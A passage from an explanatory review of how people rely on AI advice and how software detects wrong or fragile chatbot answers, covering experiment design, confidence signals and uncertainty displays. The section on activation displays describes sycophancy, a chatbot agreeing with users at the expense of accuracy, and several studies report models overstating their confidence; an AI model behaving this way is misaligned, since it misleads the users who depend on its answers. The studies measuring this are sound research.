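| No AI | Only the question | Gives the human baseline |
| AI only | No participants; researchers score the model | Gives the AI baseline |
| Plain answer | The AI's answer | Shows what the scaffold adds |
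| Uninformative cue | The scaffold attached to answers at random | Shows whether its content matters |
| Scaffold | The scaffold as designed | Gives the result |

The no-AI group also allows a tougher comparison. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across their datasets, this procedure beat showing people the AI's advice by about 4.5 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A scaffold that cannot beat this procedure may not be worth building where a second person is available.

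Researchers often don't include an uninformative cue as a control, although meaningless decoration can change behaviour. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who saw the AI's answer with a heatmap highlighting random words were more accurate and followed the AI more often than people who saw only the answer. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so following it more often was enough to improve their scores. Mishra and colleagues made their cue uninformative by design. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that read both the photos and the specifications, and it was right 75% of the time whether or not the two readings agreed. Seeing the readings agree made people follow the advice more, but didn't make them better at telling when it was wrong.

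The cue in the main condition should be as imperfect as it would be in a product. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that a precise description with a hedge reduced people's acceptance of an AI's wrong puzzle moves from 78% to 36%. But they had placed the hedges knowing which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to place them, the hedges could do more harm than good. An experiment with perfect cues gives an upper limit on what real cues could achieve.

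The model should also be wrong about as often in the trial as it is in real use. People adjust to the errors they see, and Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. A realistic error rate makes the trial more expensive because each participant sees few errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, someone who sees 40 answers will see two errors on average.

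Researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR if participants record an answer before they see the advice. But committing to an answer first is also a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they adopt advice, so it could improve judgement in every group and hide part of the scaffold's effect. One solution is to have a random half of each group answer only once, after seeing the advice.

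The analysis should treat both people and questions as samples from larger populations. Forty answers from one person are not forty independent observations, and a cue that works on twelve questions about tax may fail on the next twelve. A mixed-effects model handles both by letting people and questions vary around an average. In its probit form, which uses the same normal curve as d′:

z(P(accept)) = a + b × right + c₁ × scaffold + d × (right × scaffold) + person + question

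Here "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "scaffold" is 1 for people who have it. The coefficient b is d′ without the scaffold, and d is how much the scaffold changes d′. A negative c₁ with d near zero would mean the scaffold only made people more cautious. The model should also let the scaffold's effect vary by question.

Finally, some participants should return after several weeks. Testing them with the scaffold still in place would show whether they have started to click past it. Testing them on AI answers without the scaffold would show whether they have learned to spot weak claims, and testing them without AI would show whether their own skill has declined.

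### How many people and how many questions

Take the smallest difference that matters in the example, the 2.8 points of final accuracy between plain answers and the selective cue. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no larger than the effect divided by 2.8, which here is one point. Each person answers 40 questions drawn from a larger pool. With n people in each group and m questions in the pool:

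SE² = 2s²/n + t²/m

In this formula, s is the spread of individual scores and t is how much the scaffold's effect varies between questions. Chance alone gives a person's score over 40 questions a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If real differences between people have a standard deviation of 5 points, s² is about 65. If t is 15 points, t² is 225, so 130/n + 225/m must be at most 1.

With only 40 questions in the pool, the second term is 5.6, and no number of participants would be enough. With 450 questions it falls to 0.5, and 260 people per group is enough, or 1,040 across the four groups. The values for people and questions are assumptions that a pilot study would have to replace. The fall in accepted wrong answers from 85% to 45% is much larger, and a study of a few dozen people could detect it, so measuring overreliance takes fewer participants than measuring the quality of decisions.

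### What existing studies measure, and common mistakes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. The experiments averaged about 309 participants each, and 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowdworkers.

| Measure | Studies using it, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
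| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| How often people agreed with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switched to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Accuracy where the person first disagreed | 5 |

Five of the 13 studies that reported overreliance did not report underreliance, and the general warning would look like an improvement if judged on overreliance alone. The review does not list d′, AUC or calibration error among its measures, and it found that researchers have mostly studied classification tasks with fixed right answers. A chatbot's reply may contain ten claims, some right and some wrong, so a single accept-or-reject decision would not show which claims people judged correctly. Scoring each claim separately would help, though it multiplies the experts' work.

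Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reports of how much they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, explaining about 18% of the variation. Neither measure distinguishes following good advice from following bad advice. Participants who used the evidence more also reported relying on the AI less, so a scaffold that got people to check sources might lower trust scores while improving judgement.

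General warnings look better than they should when a question set contains too many wrong AI answers. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread across the models' levels of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. This suited their aim of testing whether people's confidence followed the models', but it would mislead anyone estimating the benefit to ordinary users. In the 100-answer example, the general warning lowers the user's score by six points. If only half the answers were right, with the same acceptance rates, the user would score 52.5% with or without the warning, and it would look harmless. If 95% were right, the warning would lower the score by nine points, and even the selective cue would score slightly lower than plain answers.

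A task also cannot reveal a scaffold's value if the user knows nothing that the model does not. Steyvers and colleagues gave people specialised multiple-choice questions, and in 82% of responses they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Explanations worded to match the model's confidence made people better at judging which answers were right but did not improve their final answers. Similarly, in the 100-answer example, a user who could only guess among four options would reach a final accuracy of about 78% with either plain answers or the selective cue. A fair test needs participants who can consult a reliable source or add information themselves, as the building manager can by checking whether the second winter was colder or remembering that a new tenant works late.

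## Finding which conclusions are fragile

The selective cue in the 100-answer example helped because it appeared mostly on wrong answers. To place such a cue, software needs a measurable signal that differs between sound and doubtful answers. With a poor signal, even a well-designed display will misplace its cues.

Some signals test fragility directly by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Others estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong.

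### Signals from a single answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The simplest signal is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the chatbot tells the building manager "six years", with a probability of 0.4 for "six" and 0.95 for "years", the whole answer has a probability of 0.38.

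Multiplying penalises long answers, since twenty tokens at 0.95 each come to only 0.36. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln pₗ)

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. "Six years" has a perplexity of 1.62 and the twenty-token answer 1.05, so the longer answer now looks safer. Both measures depend on wording as well as meaning. If "six years" and "72 months" are both likely, the model splits probability between them even though they mean the same thing.

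Most companies that sell access to frontier models do not release these probabilities (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Confidence Comes from Experience*, 2026). Developers can instead run the finished text through a separate open model, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's.

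Software can also ask the model about its own answer. In the method known as P(True), it shows the model the question and answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Stated confidence is simpler still. The model gives a number from 0 to 100 in ordinary text, so the method works with any chatbot. How people respond to the number is a separate question from whether it is reliable.

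### Signals from repeated answers

Software can also ask a model the same question several times and count how many answers match the most common one. Researchers call this agreement self-consistency. Counting matches is easy for multiple-choice letters but harder for sentences, because two sentences can have the same meaning in different words.

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The software samples several answers and passes each pair to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

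H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the manager's question about the payback time produces ten answers, of which seven mean six years, two mean nine and one means four:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30 nats, and ten that all mean six years would score 0.

The real payback time in this example is fifteen years, so ten answers of "six years" all repeat the same error. Their semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers about the service date. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reasonably describes high semantic entropy as evidence of confabulation (made-up content), but low entropy is much weaker evidence of truth.

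### Changing the question

A rewording test asks the same question in different words and compares the answers. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. They phrased each proposed decision in four ways, two of them with "not", and sampled about 30 answers per phrasing. A model that disagrees with "they should not do it" counts as endorsing the action, which puts all the answers on the same scale. Their index for each dilemma is the gap between the extremes:

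index = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

A model that endorses an action in 90% of answers under one phrasing and 30% under another has a fragility score of 0.6. The average across 39,975 decisions was 0.52, and small open models scored about 2.2 times as high as commercial ones. Some models endorsed an action in 80% to 97% of answers even when the prompt proposed not taking it. Fragility also varied by subject. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 on the financial dilemmas and 0 on the medical and legal ones. Asking models to reason step by step helped only in some cases.

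The index probably overstates the problem. Someone can reject "they should not do it" because the action is permissible, without believing that anyone should do it. Two of the phrasings also add the goal ("*goal* even if *action*", "not *goal* if *action*"), which arguably changes the question. Sampling noise raises the index slightly too, since a model evenly split under all four phrasings would still score about 0.19 on average with 30 answers per phrasing. But none of this comes close to explaining scores near 1, and a user asking for pension advice could get opposite recommendations depending on where they put the "not".

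A related test looks for contradictions between answers to different questions. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two items came first, for every pair in a 20-item timeline. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, a reader can tell without outside evidence that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The researchers' software found an order that fitted most of the answers and counted the answers that contradicted it. On a set of ancient dates, these made up 9.5% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 14.7% from OpenAI's o4-mini, both reasoning models from 2025.

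### Removing a premise or a source

To find out what a conclusion depends on, software can remove one premise or document at a time, sample new answers, and count how many still reach the conclusion. It can also add a premise. Suppose eight of ten answers blame the boiler when the manager uploads the gas bills, but only two of ten do so after the software adds that the second winter was unusually cold. Support for the conclusion has fallen by 60 percentage points, so the conclusion depends heavily on the weather. (An interface could show this change to the manager as a structured counterfactual.)

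Removing a source also shows whether the model used it. If the chatbot still gives March 2023 after the maintenance log is gone, the date came from somewhere else.

The test can miss dependence when sources overlap. If both the log and an invoice give the service date, removing either one doesn't change the answer, but removing both would. Software also can't remove a premise that nobody has stated. The cold winter appears in none of the manager's files, so a person or another model has to think of it. The number of answers needed rises quickly too. With 12 documents and ten answers per version, the software needs 130 answers, including ten with all the documents in place.

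### Checking evidence, activations and past results

An evidence check splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and searches a trusted collection for passages about each one. A model then judges whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Because the evidence comes from outside the chatbot, the check can catch an error that the chatbot repeats every time it is asked. The check fails if the search misses the right passage or the source is wrong.

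A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes each token, to predict whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on many answers labeled right or wrong. It can then score a new answer almost immediately. But it needs access to the activations, which outside developers have only for open models, and it may learn features of the training questions instead of anything general about truth.

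XConf, a system by Zhang and colleagues, estimates confidence from the model's track record. It stores earlier tasks with the model's stated confidence, the outcome and a short lesson about what went wrong. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model was about equally confident, and calculates how often the model was right. If the model's stated confidence is 90% but it was right in only 30 of those 50 cases, the success rate is 60%. The model then reads some of these cases and revises its stated confidence, and XConf averages the revised figure with the success rate. The system needs no access to the model's internals, but someone has to grade the past tasks, and a new product has no record to start from.

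### How well the signals separate right from wrong

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table averages AUC over eight question-answering datasets and gives the range across four open models. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 |
| Contradiction between the main answer and other samples | 0.63–0.74 |
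| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 |
| P(True) | 0.68–0.77 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.74–0.81 |

The probe did best of the signals in the table, but it had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same datasets. Two other methods that use activations, MIND and PRISM, each beat it on at least one model, while four others never exceeded 0.65. On one of the four models, methods that use activations did slightly worse on average across all tasks than methods that see only text. The probe reached 0.86 to 0.93 on tool use, where the model had to call software functions correctly, but no detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries. The four models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels. None of the 16 detectors removes a premise or looks up evidence, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well those two tests work.

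Combining signals may help. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for a combination of 31 features. The higher figure comes from the best run on the developers' own benchmark, so it probably overstates how well the combination works.

Outsiders can mostly test only text-based methods on the largest commercial models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its confidence in each answer. Nearly all the ratings were 90 or higher, with an average of about 98, but only 81% to 83% of those answers were right. In one test condition, a rule that flagged every answer rated below 90 would have caught four of 26 errors. Ratings from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were more spread out.

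Other models do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of its answers right and had a Brier score of 0.103. Rating every answer at 76% would have scored 0.182, so its stated confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 55% right and scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.247 from rating every answer at 55%. Designers therefore have to test stated confidence on the model they use, and possibly on the task too. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence was substantially better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.81. P(True), which helped some other models, reduced its AUC to 0.51.

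XConf did at least as well as agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons of AUC, at about a tenth of the generation cost. The tests covered four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On agent tasks, where the model carries out a series of steps with software tools, dropping the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. This is promising for companies that already check their results, for example by running automated tests on code.

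### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats each time it is asked. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

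They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models and two question sets. The "probe" rows give results for probes trained on one set and tested on the other.

| Signal | AUC, inconsistent errors | AUC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
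| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The sharp drop in semantic entropy's performance follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors have an entropy near 0, while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can look more reliable than those answers. The drops for the other signals are more informative because the definition didn't guarantee them.

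These figures suggest that semantic entropy may become less useful as models improve. If a share w of all errors is self-consistent and the right answers stay the same, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

AUC = w × AUC(self-consistent) + (1 − w) × AUC(inconsistent)

For one Qwen model on trivia, the AUC was roughly 0.45 for self-consistent errors and 0.91 for other errors. With those values, the overall AUC is 0.82 when a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.54 when four fifths are. A model could therefore make fewer errors in total while the remaining ones became harder to find.

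*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern in 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from three OpenAI models for a university course. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. These models date from 2025, but a small check of newer ones had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

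Some of this agreement was fragile. When Ding shuffled the order of the four options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all orders on only 56% of questions. An answer can therefore stay the same over fifty repetitions and still change when the options are reordered. Ding also found that software that stopped sampling once the answers converged needed 60% fewer samples, with no increase in errors.

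### Errors that models share

Asking a second model can help catch mistakes that the first one repeats, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This explains why activations from a second model improved their probe.

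Ding's results are less encouraging. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with about 38% expected from their general preferences among the options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

The two sets of results are compatible. Tan and colleagues counted how often a second model also made the error every time, on questions with free-text answers. Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, where they had just three wrong options to choose from. A second model will expose many of the first one's errors, but agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. This matters for any interface that shows users several models' answers.

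Adding more models may not help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. If their biases were independent, pooling all 15 should have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87. On two of the question sets, it reduced the bias by factors of 1.00 and 1.04, which is almost no reduction. Errors in the answer key explained only a small part of the shortfall.

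### How reasoning inflates confidence

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested open models that interpret images and found that this reasoning often makes token probabilities less useful, even as it improves accuracy. In one example, a model had to read a measurement of 2 inches from a picture. It answered 3 inches with or without reasoning, but its probability for "3" rose sharply as the reasoning moved towards that number.

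Once the reasoning contains "so the length is 3 inches", the next "3" is easy to predict. The signal is now P(answer | question, reasoning) instead of P(answer | question), and it mostly measures whether the answer matches the text before it. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length alone was not the cause. The problem was worse in a model trained to reason than in one only instructed to.

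Agreement among ten samples remained a useful sign of reliability and often became a better one, because the model reasons afresh for each sample and may reach a different conclusion. For a reasoning model, a designer would do better to compare several complete attempts than to rely on the probability of one final answer. The experiments covered only models that handle images, so the effect may be larger or smaller in text-only chatbots.

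### Showing activations during a conversation

Activations can also show how a model's behaviour changes during a conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) displayed six traits of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. One was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which could make a chatbot's conclusions depend on what the user wants to hear.

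For each trait, the researchers prompted the model to show it and then its opposite, and subtracted the average activations to get a direction, v. During a chat, they took the activations, a, at the end of the user's message and calculated how far these pointed along that direction:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

A circular chart showed the current scores, a second panel traced one trait over the conversation, and pulsing outlines marked the largest change after each message.

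The study had 246 participants in the United States. Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a chart. In a second session, 81 again had no chart, 85 saw a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 saw the version that updated. Before and after each chat, participants rated all six traits. The main measure was the typical gap between their final ratings and the average activation scores.

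People who saw either chart had gaps 0.36 standard deviations smaller than the control group's, and the updating chart reduced the gap by 0.32 more than the fixed one. Only participants without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour. The effects are modest, and the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses.

One participant, P224, had the updating chart but ignored it, saying they could judge the chatbot's honesty or toxicity by reading its replies. They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and rated its empathy +1, the maximum, but the activation score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as poor calibration, but it is unclear whether the rating or the score was more accurate. The replies did read as supportive, and no independent raters judged the conversation.

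The same doubt applies to the main result, because the study scored people against the numbers in the chart. Participants had to average those numbers over a whole chat, so they could not just copy the last one, but they could still get much of the answer from the chart. The researchers had checked the chart's numbers against prompts written to produce each trait at a set strength, and found that they matched closely. But in simulated chats with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised its score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for empathy. The study is good evidence that people can use such a display, but it did not test whether they became better at spotting wrong or fragile answers.

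### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Detects | Misses | Cost | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Unlikely wording | Confident errors, especially after reasoning | Almost nothing extra | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Answers the model rates as doubtful on review | Many repeated errors | One short extra query | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Doubts the model reports | Errors in models that rate nearly everything above 90 | A few extra words | None |
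| Agreement among samples | Answers that vary | Repeated errors | Typically 5 to 50 answers | None |
| Semantic entropy | Answers that vary in meaning | Repeated errors | Several answers, plus comparing their meanings | None if it counts answers; some versions use token probabilities |
| Rewording | Dependence on phrasing or option order | Errors that survive every version | Several answers per version | None |
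| Contradiction test | Answers that cannot all be true | Consistent falsehoods | Many related questions | None |
| Premise or source removal | What the conclusion depends on | Overlapping sources and unstated premises | Several answers per premise | None |
| Evidence check | Claims that sources contradict or do not support | Errors in the sources and failed searches | A search and comparison per claim | None |
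| Activation probe | Internal patterns linked to past errors | Some repeated errors and unfamiliar subjects | Labelled training data, then very little | Full access to activations |
| Track record | Tasks on which the model often fails | New kinds of failure | Graded past tasks, then one answer and a short review | None |

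## Showing uncertainty in words, numbers and highlights

Suppose software estimates that the chatbot's claim about the boiler's service date has a 99% chance of being right, its claim about lost efficiency 60%, and its claim of a six-year payback 20%. The designer still has to decide how to show these scores to the manager. The interface could put "I'm not sure, but" before the payback claim, print 20% beside it, or shade the claim red. It could give one score for the whole answer, or one for each step of the reasoning, each sentence or each word. It could also mark every claim, or only those with low scores.

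The meaning of a confidence score depends on how much of the answer it covers. If the three claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.20, or about 12%, while their average is 60%. An interface could reasonably show either figure as its confidence in the answer, but the manager couldn't learn from either that the date is safe and the payback time isn't. Scores for smaller parts of the answer can show this, but they take longer to read. Scores for single words may reflect only the model's uncertainty about which of two phrasings to use.

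### How readers turn words into probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested such phrases on people in 24 countries. Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but printing the numerical range beside the phrase moved their estimates closer to the IPCC's definitions.

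Readers who interpret "likely" differently may act differently on the same conclusion. If a manager takes it to mean 85%, a colleague takes it to mean 60%, and both check anything below 75%, only the colleague will check. Researchers don't agree on confidence labels either. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated a confidence of 75% as high and another treated it as medium.

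Numbers avoid arguments about vocabulary, but readers adjust them too. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, modelled how 200 people converted an AI's reported confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, that it was right:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)]

Here b is the reader's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the reader responds to changes in the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Before people had any experience with the AI, the averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A reader with those values treats 10% as 29% and 50% as 65%, but 90% as 89%. The same reader would treat the 20% beside the guess "six years" as about 41%. The estimates of w varied widely, so many readers will differ considerably from this average.

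### Hedges that follow the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between models' internal probabilities and readers' confidence in the models' answers. The discrimination gap is the difference in AUC, and the calibration gap is the difference in calibration error. On multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap arose mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

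In the experiments, 301 people each saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. For the other 179, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, long explanations were typically 115 words, short ones were 34, and statements with no explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", were 9.

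People's confidence rose as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they did not help people pick out the right answers (the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement). An interface that adds a long explanation to a weak claim may therefore make people more likely to believe the claim without helping them judge it.

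The researchers rotated all nine styles across the questions, so the hedges did not depend on whether the model was actually unsure. To estimate the effect of honest hedging, they kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and compared them with judgements of ordinary explanations. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, but people's final answers didn't improve. The judgements were real, but nobody used an interface that always hedged in this way, so we can't tell from the study whether people would learn to rely on the phrases or stop noticing them.

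Asking a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasons for doubt. In one question, a moving cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, and the model had to choose what the two then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not move in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A reader who knew some physics might have rejected the right answer because of the false caveat. A fixed phrase chosen by software would avoid this.

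### Why random hedges improved accuracy

An earlier experiment appears to show that hedges help even when they carry no information. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Everyone could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

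| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers, but impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" did not. A direct comparison of the two wordings found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so many readers' conclusion that chatbots should use the first-person wording is shaky. The only clear difference between the two was that people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again.

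Because the hedges were random, they couldn't help people identify wrong answers, so the gain in accuracy most likely came from people doing their own research. About 93% of the group without AI searched the web, and that group got 74% right. Only 19% of those with unhedged AI answers searched. Since the AI was wrong half the time, anything that led people to do their own research was bound to help. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same wariness could easily have lowered their scores.

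### Whole answers, reasoning steps and single words

In the most direct test so far, showing uncertainty in more detail did not make readers more accurate, although it should help them find the weak part of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw plain answers. A second saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw a heatmap that shaded uncertain words in red.

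The heatmap made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% for plain answers. Villavicencio and colleagues found no sign that the extra agreement was mainly with correct answers. Shading a few words may make the unshaded ones look approved. Or any such display may make a system look more careful, which would fit the earlier experiment in which a heatmap of random words made people follow an AI's verdicts on hotel reviews more often.

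The diagram did not change people's agreement with the AI, but it made them check less. With the diagram, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% with plain answers, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. However, their checks were better targeted, since they clicked and searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. People with plain answers showed no significant difference. The reduced checking and better targeting may have cancelled out, because accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

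The experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in graphic design and in their source of confidence scores. The bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence, while the heatmap used token probabilities. The researchers deliberately allowed these differences to reflect how products would work in practice. A diagram with better confidence scores, or a heatmap that shaded whole claims, might be more effective.

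Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared word highlighting with two other methods. 400 people answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half the time. One group saw highlighting on words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger colour below 37%. Another group saw a standard disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third group saw advice that gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so they had to work it out themselves, for instance by doing the last multiplication.

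On the LSAT questions, highlighting and the missing conclusion helped people resist wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, although that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. With the jars, none of the devices improved that measure, and people who saw highlighting were less willing to adopt a good estimate in full. None of the devices significantly changed accuracy on either task. Working out the missing conclusion also took people considerably longer.

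This ratio can rise just because people become more cautious. In the 100-answer example, the general warning raises it from 1.12 (0.95/0.85) to 1.15 (0.75/0.65), even though d′ falls by half. Caution alone doesn't explain the LSAT result, because people with the disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. But that result comes from two questions and wasn't repeated with the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

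### Marking only the doubtful parts

For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular chatbot users what would help them with long answers. Several wanted to see only the parts most in need of checking, and one suggested starting with claims whose confidence was below 30% or 40%. The researchers then built a system that lists the doubtful parts of an answer in order of priority. These can be dates, sentences, passages or links between two facts. For each one, the system explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

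In a test of the U-Lens system, 18 people aged 18 to 26 prepared a chatbot's answer for a teammate and could check only five points. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both interfaces used the same trained model to score individual claims.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
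| Checks spent on points with no error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on the points checked | 62.5% | 72.5% (not significantly different) |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The fall in wasted checks is large for such a small study, and suggests that a score becomes more useful when the interface turns it into a short list of things to do. Participants chose the system's first suggestion for how to check a point in only 43 of 90 cases, so they weren't simply obeying the list. But U-Lens also added written explanations and looked for contradictions within the text, so the study doesn't show which of its features made the difference. The number of wasted checks also doesn't measure how many errors people left in the text.

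Those missed errors are the main risk of marking only the doubtful parts. Six participants worried that their reading had become fragmented or that they were skipping unmarked text. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked. Another spent extra time checking whether the system had missed anything.

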